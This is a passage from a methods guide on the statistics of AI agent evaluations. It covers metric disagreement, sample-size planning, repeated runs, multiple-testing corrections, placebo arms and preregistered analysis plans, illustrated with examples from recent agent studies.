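Now plot $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ as the coordinates of a point. Because they are independent and have the same spread, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Call that direction $\theta$, let $R$ be the distance from the origin, and let $\alpha=\arccos r$. The two differences become

$$D_1=R\cos\theta,\qquad D_2=R\cos(\theta-\alpha)$$

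$D_1$ is positive on one half of the circle of directions. $D_2$ is positive on another half, which is the same half turned by the angle $\alpha$. The signs differ only in the two wedges that lie in one half but not the other. Each wedge has an angle of $\alpha$, out of a full circle of $2\pi$, so

$$P(\text{the metrics disagree})=\frac{2\alpha}{2\pi}=\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

This result is old and is also used outside statistics. *On the Approximability of Max-Cut on 3-Colorable Graphs* (2026) applies it to a network problem and calls it Sheppard's formula, although *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) credits Stieltjes with an earlier version. *Number of Sign Changes* (2019) derives it by adding the probabilities of the two mixed-sign cases, each of which is $\frac14-\frac{\arcsin r}{2\pi}$.

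When three metrics do not all rank two agents in the same order, two metrics agree and the third differs, so exactly two of the three pairs of metrics disagree. If every pair has the same correlation, the chance of such a split is therefore one and a half times the chance that a given pair disagrees.

| Correlation between the differences | Two metrics disagree | Three metrics are split |
|---|---|---|
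| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 22% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 15% |

The correlation in the formula is between the two estimated differences across hypothetical repeats of the experiment. A researcher can estimate it with the bootstrap by resampling the tasks many times, computing both differences each time, and correlating them across the resamples. The normal approximation may be poor with a few dozen tasks, especially if many end in ties.

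Running more tasks makes chance disagreements rarer when one agent is better on both metrics, but not when the agents are equal, because then both differences stay centered on zero. At a correlation of 0.8, the chance of a disagreement is 20% for equal agents. It falls to 12% if the better agent's true advantage is one standard error on each metric, and to about 3% if it is two. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the standard error, so an advantage of one standard error becomes an advantage of two.

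More data does not resolve a disagreement that comes from how the metrics are defined. In the 20-file example, B is better on small files and A on large ones, so mean F1 and pooled F1 would still rank the agents differently after thousands more files with the same mix of sizes and the same results.

### When the disagreement is the finding

Sometimes a researcher expects two metrics to disagree and designs the experiment to show it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Sight Harness*, studied an agent at the telecommunications company ZTE that turns customer requirements into technical designs, which takes more than 200 steps. They thought it failed for two separate reasons: early errors spread to later steps, and the agent couldn't find the documents it needed because customers and developers use different words.

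To address the spreading errors, they added a stored record of the agent's progress and gates that check the output of each activity and send bad work back. To address the missing documents, they added a retrieval system that matches the two vocabularies. They used the same model throughout. They measured completion, which is the share of cases whose final document passes an acceptance check, and F1, which compares the sentences of the output with those of a reference answer. Each arm ran on the same 120 cases, with 13 repetitions.

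| Added to the basic agent | Completion | F1 | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.267 | 440 |
| Gates and stored progress | 75% | 0.334 | 250 |
| Retrieval | 60% | 0.519 | 400 |
| Both | 90% | 0.569 | 170 |
| Longer prompt and more retries | 60% | 0.336 | 415 |

Gates raised completion by 25 points and F1 by 0.067, while retrieval raised completion by 10 points and F1 by 0.252. Which component ranks higher therefore depends on the metric. Wang and colleagues concluded that gates mainly help the agent finish and retrieval mainly improves what it writes. The last arm used as much computing as the full system, but its completion rate was 30 points lower, so extra computing alone doesn't explain the full system's gain.

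Had they noticed this pattern only afterwards, the explanation would have been a post hoc attribution. But they had fixed one primary measurement for each arm before the runs. They also ran a second experiment, which removed components from the full system, and set three conditions for it in advance:

- Removing the gates had to lower completion and make the work slower. Completion fell from 88.3% to 65.8%, and the time rose from 159 to 388 minutes.
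- Removing retrieval had to lower recall and F1 but change completion by no more than 5 points. F1 fell from 0.569 to 0.371, and completion by 4.2 points.
- Replacing the components with a longer prompt and more retries, at the same token budget, had to lower completion by at least 15 points. It fell by 26.7 points.

All three conditions held, and still held when Wang and colleagues varied the system's quality thresholds and retry limit in 27 combinations. The prediction could easily have failed, so this is better evidence than a pattern found by looking through the table.

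The conditions do not establish a clean separation, though. None of them required F1 to stay the same without the gates, and it fell slightly, to 0.531. The second condition held only narrowly, with completion falling from 106 to 101 of 120 cases. A rough 95% interval for that change, ignoring the pairing, runs from a gain of about 5 points to a loss of about 13, so the data are compatible with a loss well beyond the 5-point limit. To show that a change is small, a researcher needs the whole interval to fall inside the limit, not just the estimate.

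In one arm, the two metrics disagreed in a way that nobody had predicted. The full system uses separate components to write and check the output. Removing this separation lowered completion to 84.2% but raised F1 slightly, from 0.569 to 0.582. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent grading its own work too generously. This may be right, but they chose the explanation after seeing the result, and no further arm tests it.

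There are also two reasons for caution about the numbers. Wang and colleagues calculated F1 from average recall and average precision, and Opitz and Burst showed that the result is never lower than the mean of the separate F1 scores and can be higher. Wang and colleagues also describe their two experiments as independent, with different cases, yet the basic agent has exactly the same completion, recall, precision and time in both. That would be surprising in independent runs, so the second experiment may support the first less than it seems to.

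## Choosing the primary metric and the number of runs

When two metrics disagree, which one to believe depends on the experiment's purpose, which the researcher knows before the first run. The metric also affects the required size of the experiment, because some metrics need far more tasks than others to detect the same improvement.

### From a claim to a metric

A researcher should start with the claim or decision and make it specific enough to be wrong, for example, "On files like these, with the same allowance, agent B lists the planted bugs more accurately than agent A." Krishnamachari advises tying the primary metric to the main claim, and considers choosing the right metric more important than choosing the right statistical test.

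The researcher then has to decide which kind of error is worse. Suppose the files contain 100 planted bugs. Agent A finds 60 of them with 20 false alarms, and agent B finds 70 with 60 false alarms. A has the higher pooled F1, at 0.67 against 0.61. But B misses 10 fewer bugs and raises 40 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed bug costs more than four times as much as a false alarm. At $100 for a missed bug and $10 for a false alarm, A's errors cost $4,200 and B's cost $3,600, so a team that chose by F1 would pick the wrong agent.

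With the claim and the costs written down, the list of candidate metrics is usually short.

| What the experiment has to settle | Metric that fits |
|---|---|
| Which single agent to use, when the size of a win means little | Win rate |
| How well an agent finds items, when misses and false alarms cost about the same | F1 |
| How well an agent finds items, when one kind of error costs much more | Total cost of errors, or $F_\beta$ with a stated $\beta$ |
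| Whether an agent finishes jobs that are useless half done | Success rate |
| How much better one agent is, when all tasks share a meaningful scale | Mean difference in score |
| Whether an agent avoids a rare but serious failure, such as deleting data | Share of runs with that failure |

Win rate suits games, and also drafts that readers can rank but can't score.

The next step is to try the candidate metrics on a few pilot tasks. A pilot can show that nearly every run scores zero, that half the files end in ties, or that the matching rule rejects reports a developer would accept. The researcher should leave the pilot tasks out of the main experiment, because lucky results that influenced the choice of metric would otherwise count again in the final score. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) used two pilots to develop its measurements and plan the size of its experiment,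 and excluded the pilot data from its main estimates.

It is even safer to pilot only the old agent, or to hide which agent produced which result. Picking the metric where agent B did best in the pilot wouldn't bias a test on fresh tasks, but the researcher might test a claim that nobody needed. Finally, before the main runs start, the researcher fixes and records one metric, including its rules for ties, near misses, averaging and failed runs.

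### Metrics that miss real differences

A metric can match the claim and still be too insensitive to use. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people and language agents improve with practice at three games: Four in a Row, a six-by-six version of Othello, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to trap a cat. The study compared the win rates of four agents in their first ten games and in a later ten. Of the 24 win rates, 22 were zero and the other two were 10%.

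Zero wins in ten games is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 31%, so an agent could have improved a lot without any change in its observed win rate. This happened with human Othello players. The median player's win rate was zero both early and late, yet 10 of the 11 players got better at finding the best move in critical positions.

Guo and colleagues therefore judged players by the quality of their individual moves. In Four in a Row, for example, they counted how often a player chose the same column as a program that solves the game. On these metrics, most people improved steadily, while the agents' gains were erratic and often disappeared.

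Move quality gives many more data points per game, but it is useful only if it tracks good play. This is easy to accept for Four in a Row, where moves are judged against a strong solver. The Othello program looks only five moves ahead and scores positions with preset weights, so agreement with it is weaker evidence of skill. Guo and colleagues also tried several other measures of Othello play and left them out of their main set, which gave them some room to favor measures that showed learning. Choosing the measures in a pilot with separate players would have removed that doubt.

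Win rate can also be too noisy. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the others (the good side) try to identify them through discussion and votes. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies games with nine language-model agents, three of them werewolves. An agent can make a good decision and still lose because a teammate makes a mistake, so the final result is weak evidence about the quality of any single decision.

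In one experiment, agents playing Werewolf received running estimates of who the werewolves were, and a new prompt put more emphasis on following those estimates. The good side won 41% of 80 games with the old prompt and 36% of 80 with the new one, each with a margin of error of about 11 points. Detecting a true difference of five points with 80% power would take about 1,500 games per arm without pairing.

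The same metric was enough to detect a larger difference. Over 200 shared seeds, the good side won 20.5% of games without the estimates and 39.0% with them. The result changed from a loss to a win on 58 seeds and from a win to a loss on 21 (p < 0.001). Gao and colleagues do not settle why the estimates helped. Pairing by seed reduced the variance of the difference by only about 10%, so the outcome of a Werewolf game evidently still depends mostly on chance when the seed is shared.

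Measuring single decisions doesn't always help, because the relevant decision may be rare. The witch, a player who can poison someone, chose a member of the good side in 22 of 29 poisonings without the estimates and in 4 of 11 with them (p = 0.03). This large apparent improvement comes from only 40 poisonings in 400 games, and the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap.

### Gold medals and percentiles in MLE-World

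Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, had to choose between two metrics that ranked their agents differently. They trained a small model to predict a program's output without running it, to guide AIDE, an agent that writes and improves machine-learning programs. They tested five ways of using the predictions on 17 past competitions from the MLE-bench Lite benchmark, with three runs each. In one, called Fusion, the agent drafts four programs, reads their predicted outputs and combines the programs into a new one.

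The benchmark places each submission on the competition's original leaderboard of human teams. Each submission gets a percentile, the share of entries it beats, and can win a medal. The table shows the results after eight hours.

| Metric | AIDE alone | AIDE with Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medals | 6 of 51 runs (11.8%) | 3 of 51 runs (5.9%) |
| Medals of any kind | 11 | 11 |
| Mean percentile, counting invalid submissions as zero | 36.9 | 47.2 |
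| Valid submissions | 40 | 49 |
| Mean percentile of valid submissions | 47.0 | 49.1 |

AIDE alone leads Fusion on gold medals, ties it on all medals, and trails it on mean percentile. The lead in gold medals comes from only three runs. Across AIDE alone and the five guided versions, one competition supplied 17 of the 31 golds, from 18 submissions. It had only 50 teams, and gold went to the top five. Twelve of the 17 competitions produced no gold, so ranking by gold medals leaves out most of the experiment. In another competition, 150 teams had a perfect score of 1.0, and a submission that scored 0.99996 got no medal.

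Percentile has problems too, since a small change in score can move it a lot. In a competition on rewriting English text, raising accuracy from 0.964 to 0.990 moved a submission from the 6th percentile to the 47th. Mean percentile also depends on the rule for failed runs, which accounts for most of Fusion's lead. Among valid submissions, the gap shrinks from about ten points to two, so Fusion's main advantage here was producing a usable submission more often. That is a real advantage, but a reader might not guess it from the term "mean percentile".

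If Ko and colleagues chose percentile after seeing that it favored Fusion, Fusion's lead is weaker evidence. It is only partly clear when they chose it. During development, they used mean percentile to tune a rule for skipping some real program runs, before the eight-hour runs that used the rule. But the comparison in the table comes from runs without that rule. Their written defense of percentile relies on the medal counts from those finished runs, so it can't show that they chose percentile before seeing the results.

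The argument against gold medals is still sound because the medal rules and leaderboard sizes existed before any agent ran. A researcher could have predicted that agents would win gold easily in a 50-team competition and almost never in larger ones. Ko and colleagues also cite earlier work that preferred percentile for similar reasons. Fusion's ten-point lead in the eight-hour runs, however, is best treated as exploratory.

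Ko and colleagues were already using percentile when they later repeated the comparison with 12-hour runs. Fusion scored 2.1 points higher than AIDE alone, with a standard error of 3.1. The 95% interval runs from about −4 to +8, so these runs do not establish that Fusion is better. Its lead may have shrunk partly because the longer runs gave AIDE more time to produce a valid submission, and not only because the earlier lead was due to luck.

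### How many tasks an experiment needs

To plan the number of tasks, the researcher first sets the smallest effect of interest, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. For a win rate, let $p$ be the true share of decided tasks (those without a tie) that the better agent wins. The number of decided tasks needed for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level is about

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

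The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula multiplies 1.96 by the standard deviation of a single result if the agents are equal, and 0.84 by the standard deviation if the true win rate is $p$. For a true win rate of 65%, the formula gives $(1.38/0.15)^2$, or about 85 decided tasks. If a fifth of the tasks end in ties, the researcher needs about 106 in total. The exact sign test needs a few more because the number of wins must be a whole number.

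| True win rate | Decided tasks for 80% power | Power with 20 decided tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | 13% |
| 65% | 85 | 25% |
| 70% | 47 | 42% |
| 75% | 29 | 62% |
| 80% | 20 | 80% |

An experiment with 20 tasks would miss a true 65% win rate three times out of four. Any significant result would overstate that rate, because significance requires at least 15 wins out of 20, or 75%.

For a metric that averages a score over tasks, such as mean F1 per file, Krishnamachari gives a simpler rule. The researcher needs about $8(s/\Delta)^2$ tasks, where $s$ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the agents' scores, and $\Delta$ is the smallest effect of interest. If $s$ is 0.25 and $\Delta$ is 0.10, the researcher needs about 50 files.

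The standard deviation usually comes from the pilot, and that estimate is uncertain. With ten pilot files and roughly normal differences, the true value could plausibly be between 0.69 and 1.83 times the estimate. The required number of files could then be between 24 and 167, so it is sensible to plan for more than the formula gives.

Planning around an estimated effect is riskier. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), a study of social simulation with language models, used 16 configurations because the weakest estimated effect on its three metrics was about 0.90 standard deviations. Sixteen configurations give 80% power if that estimate is right, but only about 22% if the true effect is half as large. Xu and Wu avoided this risk by planning for the smallest effect they cared about rather than the effect they had seen in their pilots.

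### Twenty tasks with five runs each

A researcher with only 20 good tasks may run each one five times, which gives 100 runs per agent. The results are not all independent, because runs of the same task tend to have similar results. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity as the share of the variance that lies between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) points out that the ICC depends both on how much the tasks differ in difficulty and on how consistent the agent is.

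Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single result and $\rho$ the ICC, with $n$ tasks and $R$ runs of each. Averaging divides the part of the variance between tasks by $n$, but it divides the rest by the total number of runs, $nR$:

$$\text{Var(mean)}=\frac{\rho\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{nR}=\frac{\sigma^2}{nR}\bigl[1+(R-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the design effect. With five runs per task and an ICC of 0.5, it is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 100 runs carry as much information as about 33 independent ones. Even unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would carry only as much information as 20/0.5 = 40 independent runs. The table shows the effective number of runs for different ways of allocating 100 runs.

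| Design | ICC 0.2 | ICC 0.5 | ICC 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 tasks, 2 runs each | 83 | 67 | 56 |
| 20 tasks, 5 runs each | 56 | 33 | 24 |
| 10 tasks, 10 runs each | 36 | 18 | 12 |

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the relevant ICC is that of the differences between their scores. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) defines it this way. Pairing can make this ICC lower than the ICC of either agent's own scores.

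*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge each item ten times and found high ICCs, from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments of an item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Because these were repeated judgments rather than agent runs, a researcher should estimate the ICC from a pilot with repeated runs.

Repeated runs still add some power. Suppose agent A would win 65% of tasks on single runs, and the differences between agents follow a normal distribution with an ICC of 0.5. Comparing averages of five runs raises A's win rate to about 69%, because averaging reduces the random variation between runs. With 20 tasks, this raises the power from 25% to 38%. Using the same 100 runs per agent on 100 different tasks would raise it to about 83%.

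*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) gives a similar calculation for an experiment in which language models revised their own scaffolds. With 27 independent series of revisions, the experiment could detect an average gain of about 6.7 points with 80% power. If scores vary between reruns as much as the study measured for one scaffold, unlimited reruns would lower the detectable gain only to about 5.9 points. With twice as much variation, they would lower it to about 2.1. A pilot that measures this variation can therefore show whether to add repeats or new tasks.

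Repeats matter most when the claim concerns a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues give a figure of nine passes for detecting a two-point gain with 80% power, which accounts only for variation between runs on the same 500 tasks. Reaching 95% power would take 15 passes. The flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka has only one task, so each run counts as a separate result. Detecting the widest gap they saw between two agents on the same model would take about 66 runs of each agent, and the result would still apply only to that task.

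### When two metrics both matter

When a single metric can't represent the claim, the researcher has to say in advance what combination of results would count as success, because each combination needs its own rule.

If a win on either metric would be enough, there are two chances of a false positive, and the tests need a correction. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of two metrics has to reach 2.5%. Holm's method compares the smaller p-value with 2.5% and, if it passes, compares the other with 5%. With p-values of 0.02 and 0.04, both results are significant under Holm, but only the first is under Bonferroni. Holm gives the same protection against false positives and never yields fewer significant results. To keep 80% power for a metric tested at 2.5% instead of 5%, the experiment needs about 21% more tasks.

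The same correction applies when several new agents are compared with one baseline. In the 12-hour runs by Ko and colleagues, the best of the five guided versions scored 6.7 points higher than AIDE alone, with a standard error of 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.007. Multiplying by five gives about 0.037, so the difference is still significant at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction. But they had tuned that version on the same 17 competitions, and correcting for the number of tests does not remove that advantage.

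If the claim requires success on both metrics, each test can use the full 5% level. When the new agent is no better on at least one metric, the test on that metric gives a false positive at most 5% of the time, so the chance of a false claim is also at most 5%. Requiring both successes lowers power. Two independent tests with 80% power each would both succeed only 64% of the time, and raising that to 80% takes about 31% more tasks. The loss of power is smaller if the metrics are correlated.

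Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, tested a claim of this kind. One interface let an agent look up the tools it needed instead of showing it every available tool. The interface had to reduce the text shown to the agent without lowering recall, the agent's ability to find the right tool, by more than 0.10. The recall condition is a non-inferiority test, which succeeds if the whole confidence interval for the change in recall lies above −0.10. The interface saved about 4,013 tokens on average, and recall rose by 0.014, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.042, so both conditions held. Wang applied Holm's method to all seven of the study's primary comparisons, including these two.

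Researchers can also avoid a correction by fixing the order of the tests in advance. They test the more important metric at the 5% level and test the other, also at 5%, only if the first result is significant. But if the first metric has a p-value of 0.06, they cannot make a confirmatory claim about the second, however strong its result.

Xu and Wu used this rule to study agents that repair software. Such an agent usually runs tests before it submits a patch, but a passing test is little evidence that the patch works if the test would also have passed on the original, buggy code. In one arm, the agent learned after each passing test whether the same test passed on the original code. In the comparison arm, it got a reminder of similar length and wording without that information. The agent attempted 110 tasks twice in each arm.

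The primary metric was the share of runs that ended in a patch supported only by uninformative tests. The feedback lowered it by 7.8 percentage points compared with the reminder (95% interval 2.7 to 12.9, p = 0.0029). This result allowed a test of the second metric, the share of runs with at least one informative test, which rose by 7.4 points (1.7 to 13.0, p = 0.011). Both results would also have been significant under Holm's method. The second adds little independent support, because a run with an informative test can't also count as one with only uninformative tests.

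Before the experiment, Xu and Wu set the smallest effect of interest at 10 points. At that size, the planned power was 96.2% for the primary metric, 93.2% for the secondary one and 91.2% for both together. The estimated effects on both metrics were below 10 points, but both intervals include 10. The feedback had an effect, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was large enough to matter by the researchers' own standard. The share of bugs the agents fixed rose by only 0.5 points (−3.7 to 4.7). A team that cares only about working patches would have chosen this share as its primary metric and detected no benefit.

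The last option is a composite, which combines the metrics into one number with stated weights. The total cost of errors is a composite of misses and false alarms, and its weights are easy to interpret because they are the prices of each error. Weights such as "half F1, half speed" are harder to defend because the result depends on how the researcher scales speed. In a composite, a gain on one metric can also mask a serious loss on another, so the researcher should report the parts as secondary metrics.

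If the people who will use the result can't agree on weights, Krishnamachari suggests plotting the metrics against each other. An agent that is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one is the right choice under any positive weights. If neither agent meets that condition, the experiment can measure the trade-off but can't determine which agent is better overall.

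## Writing and locking the plan

After choosing a metric and a number of tasks, a researcher still has many decisions to make, from the exact model version to how to treat runs that crash. The researcher can settle these in a written plan before the first run.

Vaccaro's template for such plans has fields for choices specific to AI agents. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and review. The evaluators register the plan at the end of the third phase, before they collect data. The sixth phase ends with a final report that explains every departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues consider this process most worthwhile when other people will rely on the results as evidence, for example in an audit. They don't recommend it for purely exploratory work, very short deadlines or routine evaluations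 with settled methods.

They also ask evaluators to write down the purpose of the project before its technical objective. In the bug-finding experiment, the purpose might be to decide whether to add the notes file to a product, and the objective might be to estimate a difference in F1. When both are written down, a reader can check whether the measurement would inform the decision.

### Hypothesis and arms

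The hypothesis states which change should affect which outcome, and in which direction. The arms then have to differ only in that change, which can be difficult to arrange.

Companies often limit the number of tokens a coding agent may use on a task. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling the agent about the limit helps. They expected an agent that knew its budget to fix at least as many programs as one that didn't, and to waste fewer tokens. The study took 5,835 runs. Its central part used the open model qwen3-coder-30B and 136 short programs, each with a bug. At each turn the agent submitted a new version of the program and learned only how many hidden tests it passed. Each arm ran every program four times, for a total of 544 runs.

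| Limit of 1,532 tokens enforced? | Sentence added to the prompt | Runs that fixed the program |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% |
| No | States the budget | 76.5% |
| Yes | None | 53.5% |
| Yes | States the budget | 57.9% |
| Yes | Unrelated to the budget | 60.7% |

Enforcing the limit without telling the agent lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points, but it also cut the tokens used per fixed program from 13,720 to 1,179. Telling the agent about the enforced limit seems to recover some of that loss, raising the success rate from 53.5% to 57.9% (a difference of 4.4 points, 95% interval 0.7 to 8.1, p = 0.014). A researcher who had run only those two arms would probably have concluded that agents plan better when they know their budget.

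The last arm shows why that conclusion would be wrong. It is a placebo arm, named after the inactive pill in a drug trial. Its prompt contained a sentence of about the same length as the budget sentence, telling the agent that the task was "one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations". That sentence has nothing to do with budgets, yet the agent fixed more programs with it than with the budget sentence. The apparent benefit of 4.4 points splits into two parts:

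$$\underbrace{57.9-53.5}_{+4.4}=\underbrace{(60.7-53.5)}_{\text{unrelated sentence: }+7.2}+\underbrace{(57.9-60.7)}_{\text{budget instead: }-2.8}$$

Nabi and colleagues had named the difference between the budget sentence and the placebo as their primary contrast. Its 95% interval runs from −6.2 to +0.7 points, so the data are compatible with at most a 0.7-point benefit from knowing the budget.

A researcher can attribute a result only to what differs between the two arms being compared. The prompt with the budget sentence is longer than the prompt with no sentence, and it also contains information about the budget. The placebo arm also has a longer prompt, so comparing the budget arm with the placebo arm removes the difference in length.

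Running the placebo arm mattered, and so did naming the contrast in advance. Five arms allow ten pairwise comparisons, and a researcher who chose among them after seeing the results could have put the 4.4-point gain in the abstract and the placebo in an appendix. Nabi and colleagues report that gain as one of four secondary comparisons and note that it would not survive a Bonferroni correction, which would require a p-value below 0.0125.

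Even the primary contrast has a weakness, because it used only one placebo sentence. That sentence mentions an evaluation, which may itself have changed how the agent worked. If so, the −2.8-point difference compares knowing about a budget with knowing about an evaluation, and a different neutral sentence might have given a different result. In a smaller test, the result was 58.0% when the agent saw its remaining budget at every turn and 58.7% in a control arm that saw a neutral line instead, but that line also mentioned an evaluation. Nabi and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with a range of unrelated sentences.

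The two arms without an enforced limit have no placebo. The budget sentence raised the result there by 2.9 points, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of its content from the effect of adding a sentence.

A placebo can also be an imitation tool. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to choose between two ways of limiting a crash in a simulated market. In one arm, the agent could first run experiments on a copy of the market. The score was regret, which is how much worse the agent's choice turned out than the better option. For the model Luna, access to experiments lowered average regret from 8.88 to 3.79, a difference of −5.09 (−9.51 to −1.03).

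In the placebo arm, the agent had the same tools, but every call returned the same report from a different market. Average regret was 6.51, and the difference between real and placebo experiments was −2.72 (−6.26 to +0.97). Access to the tools helped, but the study doesn't establish that evidence about the market was the reason. Some of the gain may have come from using tools at all, or from reading general information about crashes. Lu and colleagues had chosen the comparison with no access as their primary contrast, and they limit their main claim to the effect of the whole package.

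### Model, prompts and tasks

A plan should give the exact version of the model, because a provider can change the model behind a name like "GPT-4". Vaccaro's template requires the version, such as gpt-4-0125-preview, the temperature, the limits on tokens and retries and, for a hosted model, the date of access. For a model the researchers run themselves, it requires the exact model file and any compression they applied.

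The plan should include the prompts word for word. One irrelevant sentence changed the token-budget result by 7.2 points, so a summary could easily omit something that affects the result. If a language model will score the answers, the plan should also include that model's version, its prompt, and a rule for cases where it refuses to give a score.

The plan should list every task or give a mechanical rule for selecting them. Nabi and colleagues numbered the 164 programs in their main collection and set aside every sixth one for development, which left 136 for the main experiment. With that rule fixed, nobody could move an awkward program from one set to the other. The plan should list every model and prompt for any planned robustness checks too.

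The scoring code needs testing before the researcher locks the plan, because a well-chosen metric doesn't help if the code computes something else. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found such a fault while working with a benchmark of customer-service agents. An agent passes a task if it leaves the database in the same state as the reference solution would. To check this, the scoring function resets the database and runs the reference solution, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterward. This causes no problem in the benchmark's own program, which scores each run once. Chen's program scored each run again after it ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself.

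The correction lowered the recorded success rate over 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5% and moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place to third among four agents. Two of Chen's simple checks guard against such faults: a run that accomplishes nothing must fail, and the reference solution must pass. In the bug-finding experiment, the researcher can score an empty report, which should get an F1 of 0, and the answer key, which should get 1.

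### Decision rule, failed runs and stopping

The plan names the statistical test and the primary metric, including the metric's rules for ties, near misses and averaging. It also needs a decision rule that covers every possible result. If the researcher sets a smallest effect of interest, the rule can distinguish three outcomes: a difference, no difference large enough to matter, and an unresolved result.

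Nabi and colleagues had set their smallest effect of interest at 10 points. The interval from −6.2 to +0.7 lies entirely between −10 and +10, so they concluded that the budget sentence and the placebo were equivalent by that standard. The standard is rather loose, since the interval includes losses of five or six points, which some companies would care about. Because the researchers fixed the 10 points in advance and reported the interval, readers can apply a stricter limit.

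Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, derived their smallest effect from a formula. Their system checks records against an organization's rules and refuses any conclusion that the agent's checks don't support. They wanted to know whether guiding the agent toward useful checks would raise its score, on a scale from 0 to 100. On development tasks, a planner that already knew which checks to make scored 30.79 points more than the unguided agent. They set the smallest effect at a fifth of that gap or 5 points, whichever was larger:

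$$\delta=\max(5.0,\;0.2\times30.79)=6.16$$

For the main model, guidance raised the score by 15.6 points (12.5 to 18.6), well above the minimum. For a smaller model, the gains in eight comparisons were between 0.6 and 3.1 points, and every interval ended below 6.16. Khosravi and Huo still did not conclude that guidance made no meaningful difference to the smaller model. They had decided in advance to draw that conclusion only if the test for it had at least 80% power, and its power was 71%. The rule was cautious, since low power makes an equivalence test likely to fail but doesn't invalidate one that succeeds. Even so, following the rule was better than dropping it after seeing favorable intervals.

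Failed runs need a rule because a researcher can defensibly exclude a refusal or malformed answer, retry it, fill in a value or count it as a failure. Vaccaro points out that this choice can change the result substantially. Lu and colleagues required all 48 planned pairs of decisions before drawing a conclusion about a model. Luna completed all 48, but Sol and Terra completed only 20 and 16 because of empty outputs and an infrastructure failure, so the researchers left both comparisons unresolved. Using only the complete pairs would have been risky, because a model may return empty outputs more often in difficult markets.

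The stopping rule is usually a fixed number of runs. A plan can also allow stopping early for reasons unrelated to which arm is ahead, such as reaching a spending limit.

The plan then lists the secondary metrics, followed by the pilot history. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts in a pilot is legitimate, but readers should know if the registered prompt is the one that gave the expected result.

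### A plan for the bug-finding experiment

The imagined experiment on the notes file needs a third arm for the same reason the token-budget experiment needed a placebo. In that arm, the agent can write notes but not reread them, which separates the benefit of remembering from the benefit of going over the code again.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether rereadable notes are worth building into the product |
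| Hypothesis | Being able to reread its notes raises the agent's F1 |
| Arms | A: no notes file. B: a notes file that the agent can write to and reread. C: a notes file that it can write to but not reread |
| Primary contrast | B minus C |
| Model and prompts | Exact model version and settings; the same token allowance in every arm; full prompts attached, with instructions of equal length in B and C |
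| Tasks | 60 files drawn at random from a list of 300, with five planted bugs in each |
| Runs | Two per file in each arm, 360 in all, in random order |
| Primary metric | F1 for each run, averaged over the two runs and then over files. A hit is a report within three lines of a planted bug that describes the right fault; each bug can match one report. The person matching reports to bugs doesn't know the arm |
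| Test | 95% bootstrap interval for the paired difference, resampling whole files |
| Smallest effect of interest | 0.10 |
| Decision rule | Interval above zero: rereading helps. Interval inside −0.10 to +0.10: any effect is too small to matter. Both: it helps, but too little to matter. Otherwise, a harmful effect if the interval is below zero, and unresolved if not |
| Failed runs | A crash by the agent, or running out of tokens, counts as missing every bug. A run that a provider outage interrupts starts again, whatever it had found |
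| Stopping rule | Stop after 360 runs; nobody compares the arms before then |
| Secondary results | B minus A on F1; precision, recall, cost per run, and win rate with ties counted as half |
| Pilot history | Ten other files, one model, four drafts of the prompt, arm labels hidden; standard deviation of the paired differences about 0.25 |

The formula in the previous section gives 50 files for these values, and the other ten allow for some error in the pilot's estimate.

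If the team only wanted to know whether adding the notes file improves the product, B minus A would be the better primary contrast. A gain would justify shipping the file, but the team couldn't attribute the gain to memory.

Writing the plan also lets the researcher see, before starting, that a small experiment could easily fail to settle the question. The standard error of the difference is about $0.25/\sqrt{60}=0.032$, so the 95% interval extends about 0.063 to each side of the estimate. The interval fits between −0.10 and +0.10 only if the estimate is within 0.037 of zero. Even if the two arms are exactly equal, that happens only about three quarters of the time.

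### Time stamps, hashes and registries

Locking a plan means storing it so that other people can detect later changes. The simplest way is to upload it to a public registry such as the Open Science Framework, which records the date. The researcher can keep the plan private until the paper appears and then link to it. Carro and colleagues also allow registrations that only selected reviewers can see, which suits some safety evaluations.

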